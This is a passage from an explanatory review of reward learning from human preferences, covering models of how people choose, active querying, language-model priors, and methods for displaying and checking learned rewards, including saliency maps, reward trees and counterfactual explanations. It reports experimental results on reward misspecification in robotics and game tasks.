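People may also answer for reasons other than to report what they like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Errors aren't purely random either, because people attend to some features more than others.

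The same paper cites evidence that raters who apply principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness to a language model's answers have a lot of discretion, and that their judgements often vary. This disagreement is hard to interpret, because the noisily rational model predicts some of it even among people who want the same thing. If each of two people picks the better option with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They would agree only 61% of the time at p = 0.73, as in the coffee task, and 82% of the time at p = 0.9. The same formula gives how often one person would repeat their own answer, if their errors were independent. To show that two people want different things, a researcher therefore has to find that they agree with each other less often than each agrees with themselves.

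### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the standard model, in which people compare the total reward in each clip, against one based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If Σ(A) is the reward earned in clip A, the summed-reward model is

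P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σ(A) − Σ(B)]))

Regret also uses V, the value of a situation to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. When actions have certain results,

regret(A) = V(start of A) − [Σ(A) + V(end of A)]

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it.

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from its destination. In clip A it drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the user is equally likely to pick either. The value at the start is −5. Clip A ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that the user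 picks A 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what a person would do.

The models can also favour different clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The summed-reward model favours the first clip because that car has not yet lost any reward.

To find out which model fits people's choices better, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. Each participant practised driving the delivery van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

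Each model's score is its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people chose. The regret model scored 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50:50 every time. Where a clip began and ended also influenced participants' choices, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward. This supports Marklund and colleagues' assumption that people take into account what they expect to happen after the clip.

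The regret model is therefore better here, but neither model predicts people well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 0.57. Part of the loss comes from pairs that participants called "the same", where no model can have a loss below 0.69. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best route, which the game was designed to make hard to find.

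The system's model of how people choose between clips affects what it learns. Suppose the van earned +1 per step instead of −1. Under the summed-reward model, this would not change comparisons between clips of equal length, because both clips' totals would rise by the same amount. But the van would then earn the most by never arriving. The proof that noisy choices between fragments determine the reward function almost completely therefore depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices made according to regret always determine the best policies, provided the system also assumes that people choose by regret.

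### Fitting the person to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer, whereas researchers usually respond to a poor model of the user by looking for a better one. They used a similar delivery game, again taught participants the reward function, and tested three changes: displaying each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, teaching people to calculate one of these quantities, and rewording the question. A control group in each experiment answered without the change.

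| Change | Intended model | People (changed / control) | Choices fitted the model better? | System learned a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, a worse one |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
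| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical, because the system would need to know the reward function it is trying to learn. Rewording the question is easy, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, one wording was meant to make people consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards the regret model instead.

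The one failure in the last column shows that answers that fit the model better don't always lead to a better learned reward. After training, people followed the summed-reward model closely, but the system learned less from them than from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that summed reward leaves even when people follow it perfectly.

Asking about immediate outcomes might still help with the confusion between means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe, because a player who has to ignore what comes next has less reason to reward an agent for reaching the top of the ladder. Nobody tested this in these experiments, which used small groups of nine or ten. The two models also differ much less when users rate a language model's answers one at a time, since there is no sequence of steps to judge.

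### Choosing the next question

A system that can choose its questions should need fewer of them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues built one for simulated driving in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017). It picked the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards, a method called volume removal, and learned faster than systems that didn't choose their questions.

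*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in this rule, volume removal. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the user can't see the difference. The paper proves that no question scores higher under volume removal than one that shows the same trajectory twice. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a more useful one instead.

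They proposed choosing the question Q whose answer has the most mutual information with the weights w:

I(w; answer | Q) = H(answer | Q) − average over w of H(answer | w, Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is how unsure the user would be of their answer, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question is easy for the user to answer, but the robot can't predict what the answer will be.

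For example, in the earlier coffee task, the robot assigns equal probability to candidate A, under which only uprightness counts, and candidate B, under which uprightness and the laptop count equally.

| Question | Chance of picking the second option under A | Under B | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same carry, shown twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 bits |
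| X (upright, near the laptop) or Y (tilted, well clear) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.160 bits |
| A tilted or an upright carry, both at the same distance from the laptop | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.814 | 0.795 | 0.019 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish the first two questions, because the robot considers both answers equally likely for each. The third question misled the robot earlier, when five truthful answers convinced it that the laptop didn't matter. That question carries about an eighth as much information as the choice between X and Y, so a robot following this rule would not have asked it.

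The robot can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop once no question is worth more than its penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.05 bits, the choice between X and Y is worth asking about and the third question isn't. Asking about X and Y a second time would yield less information, 0.127 bits, because the robot already has some idea of the answer.

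The calculation relies on the assumed model of the user, including β, so if that model is wrong, the robot chooses bad questions as well as misreading the answers. The robot may also ask about differences in the weights that are too small to change how it carries a cup. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that mutual information is the right measure to maximize only if the aim is to learn the weights themselves.

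### How many answers are enough

An answer to a question with two options gives at most 1 bit of information. Picking one reward function out of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits, and therefore at least ten answers, even from a user who never errs. At 0.16 bits per answer, it would take more than sixty answers, and published tests often stop much sooner.

Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant 30 questions, 15 chosen by mutual information and 15 by another method. Fifteen people answered questions about simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. These results show which method was better after 15 answers, but not whether 15 answers were enough to satisfy anyone.

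Knox and colleagues' data give a better idea of how many choices are enough, because the researchers knew the true reward. They divided the 1,812 choices into training sets of different sizes. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, both were less reliable, but the regret model succeeded more often. The reward had only a handful of features, and the system learned it from clips it hadn't chosen.

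More recent systems use fewer answers because they start with more information. In their 2026 study, Merker and colleagues used ten questions per task with twelve people. The robot had already learned from demonstrations which features were reliably specified. It kept what it had learned about those, started afresh on the underspecified one and treated the apple and the fork as probably irrelevant. In simulation, this starting point beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Both tests also relied on information beyond the answers, since each simulated user had first given ten demonstrations and, in the study with people, the researchers told the robot which feature was underspecified.

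Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions, by choosing between clips, with the effort of demonstrating. Their participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, as did another group who had guided the arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There is little sign that answering questions takes much less mental effort.

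### What a language model can supply

A language model already contains a lot of general knowledge about what people want, for example that coffee should stay in the cup. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use this knowledge as the starting point for learning. The user describes what they want, and the system asks a language model several times to turn the description into weights. Candidate weights close to these suggestions get a higher starting probability. The system then updates the probabilities with the user's choices:

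P(w | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | words)

Mahmud and colleagues tested this with simulated users on two tasks, planning car routes and moving a household robot around a grid. The route planner had ten features, including speed, safety and scenery. In both tasks, the description alone largely set the weights' relative sizes, and further choices hardly changed them. They suggest that the choices mainly set the weights' overall scale, which has the same effect as β. In the route task, a system that learned only from choices came to predict the user's choices equally well, but in the household task its weights were still far off after 30 questions.

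How much a language model helps depends on which one is used. After five answers in the household task, the system correctly predicted 82% of unseen choices without a language model, 92% with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 83% with GPT-4o-mini. Despite the slightly higher accuracy, GPT-4o-mini led to worse behaviour than using no language model, because it inferred badly wrong weights from some of the instructions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the simulated users' instructions described their true preferences, which makes the task easier than it would be with a person who forgets to mention something they care about.

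A language model can therefore suggest features, rule out irrelevant ones and translate a clear request into approximate weights. It can't determine how much risk to the laptop this user would accept to keep the cup level unless the user says so. Mahmud and colleagues also don't address requests that depend on a feature the system doesn't have.

They also used the language model to predict which questions the user would be able to answer. In route planning, a simulated user could answer about 64% of questions picked at random, but only 43% of those the system ranked as most useful. This drop is not surprising, because the ranking favours questions that each candidate user would answer almost at random. Ranking by mutual information avoids this problem. Screening questions with the language model raised the share the user could answer from 43% to 58%.

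### Feedback on bad behaviour

The number of answers matters less if they all concern the same kind of behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are trained on too few failures to recognise failure. These models are neural networks that use a video of a robot to score how well it is doing a task described in words. Developers train them mainly on successful attempts, because failures are expensive, sometimes dangerous, and often thrown away.

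Three reward models were compared with human evaluators who had scored real robots' attempts at the same tasks. For each pair of attempts that an evaluator had scored differently, the comparison checked whether the model ranked them in the same order. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. Only one evaluator scored each set of attempts, so these figures don't show how often a second evaluator would have agreed with the first.

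The models' errors tended to be overestimates. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid. In another, nuts spill outside the plate. The models' scores kept rising through both failures because the robot seemed to be making progress.

The researchers then gave examples of failure to one of the models, which used GPT-5 (released in August 2025). Descriptions in words made little difference, so a model can be given a description of a spill and still fail to penalise one in a video. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, improving accuracy required videos with a score for every moment, which raised it by about 10%.

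Tian and colleagues consider the objection that robots lack senses such as touch, and reply that the human evaluators judged the attempts well without those senses. They also consider having the model report its uncertainty instead, but argue that its false approvals are very hard to calibrate if it has seen only successes. The shortage of failure data may be easing, since *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists newer collections that include failures, one with about 5,000 labelled by cause. The large standard collections still consist mostly of successes.

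The same problem affects a robot that learns from one user. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated clips because running arbitrary movements on a real arm would have been unsafe. If a safety filter had removed the dangerous movements, the participants could not have rejected them.

### When the user tires, stops or changes their mind

All these methods need someone to keep answering carefully. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who learned to calculate regret, then had to learn a new game, reported being less able to focus than those who learned to add up rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue explains why the training had no clear effect on their choices.

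A tired user answers more randomly, and the system may not notice. Suppose the user's true weights are B, and the robot asks ten questions like the choice between X and Y, assuming β = 5. If β really is 5, the robot ends up favouring A about 3% of the time. If fatigue has lowered β to 1, this rises to about 26%. In about one case in ten, the robot becomes at least 98% sure of A. It would then have little reason to ask again, because it would calculate that further answers were worth almost nothing.

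If the user stops answering questions early, the starting probabilities determine whatever the answers left open. These probabilities come from a designer, a language model or earlier demonstrations, and the user may not know what they are. Mahmud and colleagues suggest letting the user decide when to stop, after seeing the system's current predictions and explanations. This only works if the user can tell from the predictions and explanations what is still missing.

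Bayes' rule, as these systems use it, also gives old answers the same weight as new ones. If someone answers ten questions as a person who doesn't mind the laptop and then buys a more expensive one, it takes about ten new answers just to bring the robot back to 50:50. Giving old answers less weight would speed this up, but the robot would also forget preferences that haven't changed, so the user would have to keep teaching it that the cup should stay upright.

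## Ways to display a learned reward, tested without people

To decide when to stop teaching, a user needs some way to see what the system has learned so far. Researchers have built several kinds of display for this and tested some of them without recruiting users, either by reading the displays themselves or by giving them to a computer program.

### Showing weights or showing behaviour

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide reward explanations into two families, with three types in each. Feature displays present the features and their weights. Behaviour displays present what the reward leads the system to do. For the coffee robot with a weight of 0.5 on uprightness and 0.5 on distance from the laptop, the six types might look like this:

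| Display | Family | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reward | Features | Uprightness 0.5, distance from laptop 0.5, apple 0, bowl 0, fork 0, marker 0 |
| Part of the reward | Features | Only the two features that count |
| Broader concepts | Features | One weight for "avoiding damage" in place of several features |
| Sample trajectories | Behaviour | The best possible carry, and perhaps the worst |
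| Summary of the policy | Behaviour | Clips of the moments when a wrong move would cost most, such as passing the laptop |
| Reward broken down by feature | Behaviour | Route Y earns 0.35 for uprightness and 0.40 for distance from the laptop, and route X earns 0.45 and 0.10 |

Each family leaves the user with something different to work out. A user who sees the weights has to predict what the robot will do, here by calculating that route Y scores 0.75 and route X scores 0.55. This is easy with two features and two routes, but few people could do it with ten features and a long task. A user who watches the robot take route Y has to infer the weights. Many different weightings favour Y, so the clip looks the same whether the robot balances the two features or would tip out the coffee to protect the laptop. The breakdown by feature partly helps with both tasks, but only if the user understands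 the features.

Sanneman and Shah expected feature displays to work better in simple tasks and behaviour displays in complex ones. Their 2021 paper proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give two reasons to display the reward instead of only watching rollouts. First, when a rollout goes badly, the viewer can't tell whether the system learned the wrong reward or learned the right one but failed to find good behaviour for it. Second, they expect goals to stay simpler than the means of reaching them as systems become more capable. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city and he can predict where they will end up without being able to predict a single turn.

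### Saliency maps and hand-made tests

In a weighted sum, each weight is the amount by which the reward changes when its feature goes up by one. A neural network has no list of weights, but it is possible to measure the same thing in one situation at a time, by calculating how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly:

saliency of input i = ∂R / ∂xᵢ

If the learned reward is a weighted sum, its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. If the reward is a network that takes images as input, the gradient has a number for each pixel, which researchers plot as a heat map called a saliency map. A single pixel rarely matters in a large image, so researchers can instead make an occlusion map by blurring one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes.

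Michaud and colleagues applied both methods to networks that had learned from examples labelled with the true reward. This should be much easier than learning from people's choices. In the first task, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid and earned 1 for covering a goal square, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The game's own rule finds the goal in the image before the step and checks whether the agent covers it in the image after. But the saliency maps were bright almost entirely in the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had found a shortcut. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the network could give 0 when it saw a goal and 1 when it didn't. They tested this guess with images they had made by hand:

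| Hand-made image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent reaching one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Well below 0 |

The saliency map showed which image the network was using, but to identify the shortcut, the researchers still had to come up with an explanation and a way to test it.

The learned reward is wrong, but it did little harm. When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners, an agent trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Covering a goal still leaves one fewer in view, so the learned reward is still higher for covering a goal than for anything else the agent can do. To make the reward fail, they had to imagine a stranger environment, where the agent would head for an object that removes all the goals when touched and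 would get no true reward.

The second test used Atari video games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball's position. The score display changes one frame after the reward, too late to help predict it. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. There the score changes in the same frame as the reward, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits.

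Removing the score display made the learned reward for *Seaquest* very noisy, but again this affected behaviour less than one would expect from the map. With the score on screen, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, or 41% of what an agent trained on the true reward scored. Without it, the agent scored 540, or 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward scored, also without the display.

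Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps flag too many possible problems, because they treat every change in the reward's output as important. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but leaves behaviour the same. Behaviour can change a lot even when the outputs change only slightly, as happens when the rewards of the best and second-best situations are swapped. The maps can also miss problems, and the researchers warn that a normal-looking map could falsely reassure engineers.

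### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Part of the trouble is that many equivalent rewards lead to the same behaviour, and a system may learn one that is hard to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose searching among the equivalents for the simplest and showing the user that one. Their method changes the reward only by potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same in any environment. A neural network supplies the potential of each situation, and the system adjusts this network to make a cost as low as possible. They tried two costs:

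sparsity cost = average of f(r)

smoothness cost = average of f(this step's reward − the next step's reward)

Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). A low sparsity cost means most rewards are near zero, so the user has only a few numbers to look at. A low smoothness cost means the reward changes little from step to step, so the user can follow the trend.

In the earlier side-table example, one version of the reward seemed to punish the robot for delivering the coffee. Suppose the search can choose the potentials of the coffee machine and the side table, while the user's potential stays at zero because the trip ends there.

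| Version | Machine to side table | Side table to user | Machine straight to user | Sum of absolute rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 18 | −10 | 6 | 34 |
| Original | 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Simplest | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The simplest version has a potential of 9 at the machine and 10 at the side table. The only reward left is a penalty of 3 for carrying the cup past the laptop, which is the only thing that affects the robot's choice of route. A user who saw this version would have no reason to "correct" the 18 and send the robot past the laptop. They might wonder why delivering coffee earns nothing, but both routes end in a delivery, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

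Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent earned 1 at a goal in the corner. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also recovered a more complicated reward for following a particular path.

The method did much worse on rewards that a system had learned. The researchers trained reward models on simulated choices and on demonstrations by a trained agent, and neither kind was easy to understand even after simplification. In a task about driving an underpowered car up a hill, the method made learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. The researchers think this noise is probably real error in the learned rewards, because the method left no noise when it removed simple disguises from the true reward. A user looking at a plot of such a learned reward could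 therefore tell that something was wrong with it, but would have trouble identifying the problem.

The method could remove more of the noise by treating more rewards as equivalent, but this would be risky. In the earlier example of the cup and the coaster, showing rewards of 4 and 0 in place of −96 and 100 would be simpler, but it would hide that the robot will refuse to put the cup down once it has a better gripper. Jenner and Gleave avoid this problem by using only potential shaping. They point out that shaping can still make a task easier or harder to learn, so a robot trained on the original reward may not behave like one trained on the simplified version the user sees.

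### Rewards built as decision trees

The system can also learn a reward in a form that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, with a reward at the end of each branch, called a leaf. A tree for the coffee task might check whether the cup is within 20 centimetres of the laptop and, if it isn't, whether the cup is tilted by more than 10 degrees. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can express a sharp limit, such as a distance beyond which the laptop no longer matters.

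*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) describes a system that learns such a tree from a user's choices between trajectories. It gives each trajectory a score that fits those choices, divides the score evenly among the trajectory's steps, and sets each leaf's reward to the average value of the steps that fall into it. For example, suppose two carries of ten steps have scores of 10 and 2, so their steps are worth 1 and 0.2 each. The better carry spends two steps near the laptop and the worse one spends eight. The leaf for "near the laptop" gets (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.36, and the leaf for "away from the laptop" gets 0.84.

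The system grows the tree by repeatedly adding the question that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. It then prunes the tree to the size at which it best predicts the user's choices, with a penalty for each leaf.

Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four simulated control tasks with 600 to 620 choices each, which would take a person about an hour. When a program made the choices using the true reward, agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. They then collected choices from 62 people. Learning from these choices worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed for a maze and for driving a car to a goal.

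They found what had gone wrong with the car by reading its tree. The first two questions sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but further down, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, so in most of the successful examples it had driven straight ahead. Because the method spreads credit evenly over a trajectory, it had rewarded things that merely tended to happen on the way to success. The trained car sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it, and the learned reward ranked one such attempt in the top tenth.

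In another test, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. Plots of the tree's leaves showed a region of high reward that extended past the edge of the food the agent was meant to reach, and the agent sometimes stopped just short of the food. Spreading the same number of choices over more of the training fixed this, because the person could react to the agent's later mistakes.

These trees branch on measurements such as distance and speed. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), the method was broadly competitive with neural networks at simulated aircraft handling. The trees had about 20 leaves, which the researchers consider few enough to understand as a whole.

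In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) extended the idea to images. Each question in their tree is a small network that gives a probability of going left or right, so the system can train the whole tree at once, as it would a neural network. The tree can then compute a reward in two ways. The soft version averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The hard version uses only the most probable leaf, so a person can trace the reward back through a few decisions.

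Their clearest result comes from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. A program compared pairs of attempts using this reward. All the attempts came from random play, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart gets anywhere near the limit. The table gives the average true reward, out of 200, of agents trained on each reward:

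| Reward used in training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard version | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft version | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because a rollout from the usual starting position would show a perfectly balanced pole, and nothing looks wrong until the cart starts somewhere unusual. A user can see the problem in the tree before anyone trains an agent, because the tree has only three questions, mostly about the pole's angle, and none marks the limit on the cart's position.

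This is good evidence that the tree contains the necessary information. But the fault is that the tree has no question about the cart's position, and a reader has to remember that the position matters to notice this. Kalra and Brown knew what to look for because they had written the true reward themselves. A user who had forgotten to mention the laptop might just as easily fail to notice that it is missing from the tree.

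Trees also become harder to read as the task gets more complicated. In a grid world where each square showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, Kalra and Brown could see from heat maps which strokes each question depended on. With digits from 0 to 9 they needed a deeper tree. Agents trained on it did well, but they found it difficult to say exactly how the tree sorted the digits. The hard version also scored somewhat lower in this task, reaching 92.9% of the best possible score, compared with 97.3% for the soft version and 97.7% for a neural network.

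For Atari games, the researchers displayed the images that each question in the tree sent most confidently to the left and to the right. In *Breakout*, the tree rewarded images with missing bricks, but they found no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick. In *Beam Rider*, a shooting game, it gave a high reward when the player was about to hit an enemy ship and none when the ship exploded. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to treat the flash as undesirable. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network's reward did the same, but the researchers could discover the problem with that reward only by training agents on it.

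This readability came with lower game scores. Over the middle half of the training runs, the best tree averaged 29 points in *Breakout* and 95 in *Beam Rider*, compared with 49 and 255 for the neural network. In both games, the best tree used the soft version, which people can't trace.

### Counterfactual trajectories

People often explain a choice by comparing it with an alternative. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, apply this to learned rewards of any form, including neural networks. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same situation and then diverge. One is part of what the system did, and the other is something it could have done instead. The explanation also gives the average reward per step that the learned reward function assigns to each.

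In the coffee task, the robot might show that it took route Y and earned a reward of 0.75, and that route X would have earned 0.55. Route X keeps the cup more upright, so the user can infer that the robot gives up some uprightness to stay away from the laptop. The user learns more from this comparison than from a clip of route Y alone, and doesn't need to know about features or weights.

Almost any alternative would fit this definition, so the system needs a way to choose a helpful one. Wehner and colleagues took six criteria from earlier research on explanation:

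| Criterion | What the system prefers | How it measures this |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | The absolute difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Two similar trajectories | The distance between matching steps, based on positions, actions and surrounding objects |
| Diversity | Something new to the user | Differences from earlier explanations in length, starting time, and whether the alternative was better or worse |
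| State importance | A start at a moment when the choice matters | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others |
| Realisticness | An alternative that the system might plausibly choose | The alternative's average reward minus the original's |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | The total number of steps |

The paper's printed formula for state importance gives the highest score to states where the policy is most undecided, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

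The system rescales each measure to between 0 and 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. The measures often conflict. For example, two nearly identical trajectories usually earn nearly identical rewards, so increasing proximity tends to reduce validity.

The search for a good alternative adapts Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from a situation in the original trajectory and the actions the system could have taken there. In each round, it picks a branch that has scored well or has rarely been tried, adds a new action, and continues at random until the trajectory ends. It then scores the result on the six criteria and uses the score to update its estimates for the actions that led there. After ten rounds, it takes the action with the best estimate and moves to the next step, where stopping is also an option. It repeats this from every situation in the original trajectory and shows the user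 the best pair it found.

Wehner and colleagues compared this tree search with random alternatives and with a simpler method that departs from the original trajectory three times and then follows the system's usual policy. On average, the tree search took 15 seconds per explanation and scored 1.44 on the combined criteria. The simpler method took 5 seconds and scored 1.32, and random alternatives took almost no time and scored 1.10.

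### A neural network in place of a person

An explanation may score high on the six criteria without teaching anyone anything. Instead of recruiting people to test whether they learned from the explanations, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on the explanations and measured how well it could then predict the learned reward.

The task was a small grid world representing a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each of seven people rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. A system learned a version of this reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations. For each of three ways of generating explanations, the researchers trained a four-layer network on 800 explanations. They described each trajectory by 46 features, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher. The network learned to predict the average reward of a single trajectory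 and the difference in reward between the two trajectories in a pair. The researchers tested it on 600 new pairs drawn from all three methods.

The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in the reward. Explanations from the tree search led to the best predictions, followed by those from the simpler method, with random ones far behind. The learned reward was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike, which probably limited how well any reader could have predicted it.

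The researchers also generated explanations with 30 different weightings of the criteria. The network tended to learn more when they gave validity more weight. Giving sparsity more weight made little difference or slightly reduced learning.

These results show that the explanations contain usable information about the learned reward, since the network had no other source. But the network had advantages over a user. A person would need more than three hours to look at 800 explanations at 15 seconds each. The network also received a list of features that included the two that determine the true reward, people saved and time on the extinguisher, whereas a user watching the clips would have to work out what to pay attention to.

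The results also depended on which program read the explanations. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, which can only add up weighted features, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the simpler method's explanations led to better predictions than those from the tree search. They treat this as weak evidence because the linear model did so badly overall. Still, if two programs rank the explanations differently, neither ranking is a reliable guide to which ones would help a person. Wehner and colleagues also note that a network can use dozens of features at once and a person only a few, so sparse explanations may help people much more than they helped the network.

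A poor result with a stand-in is also hard to interpret. The linear model learned little from explanations that taught the network a good deal, so a program's failure doesn't prove that the explanation lacks the information. A person given only a few examples might do better than either program, because they already know that the goal is probably to rescue people from the fire.

The stand-in also didn't have to do an important part of a user's job, which is to compare the displayed reward with what they want. It only had to reproduce the learned reward, and would have scored just as well if that reward had favoured leaving people in the fire. The researchers who read saliency maps and trees did make such a comparison, but they were experts who had the true reward written down.

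## Checking a learned reward with test questions

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE (reward verification and learning using explanations), a procedure for testing whether a learned reward matches what the user wants. The system explains its reward in a particular situation, a tester approves or rejects the explanation, and the system revises its reward until it passes the test.

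Saisubramanian (2024) argues in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* for testing while the system is still learning, because a check at the end leaves little room to correct the reward.

### A car that has never seen a dog alone

The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives, ranked in pairs. In the recordings, the drivers always stop for a pedestrian walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. Four rewards fit this data. The weights below are one way to write them, using four features: a pedestrian, a dog, the two together, and a harmless object such as a plastic bag.

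| Reward | What the car should stop for | Weights | Stopping for a pedestrian with a dog | Stopping for a dog alone | Stopping for a plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Pedestrians | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ | Pedestrians with dogs | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R₃ | Pedestrians or dogs | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R₄ | Anything | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The user wants R₃. More recordings of the same kind won't help the car find it, because the first three features always occur together and the recordings reveal only the sum of their weights. REVEALE looks for the missing information in the following way:

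1. The system calculates a posterior from the ranked trajectories, using the noisily rational model, and picks the most probable reward.
2. The tester chooses a situation from the recordings and asks the system to explain its reward there.
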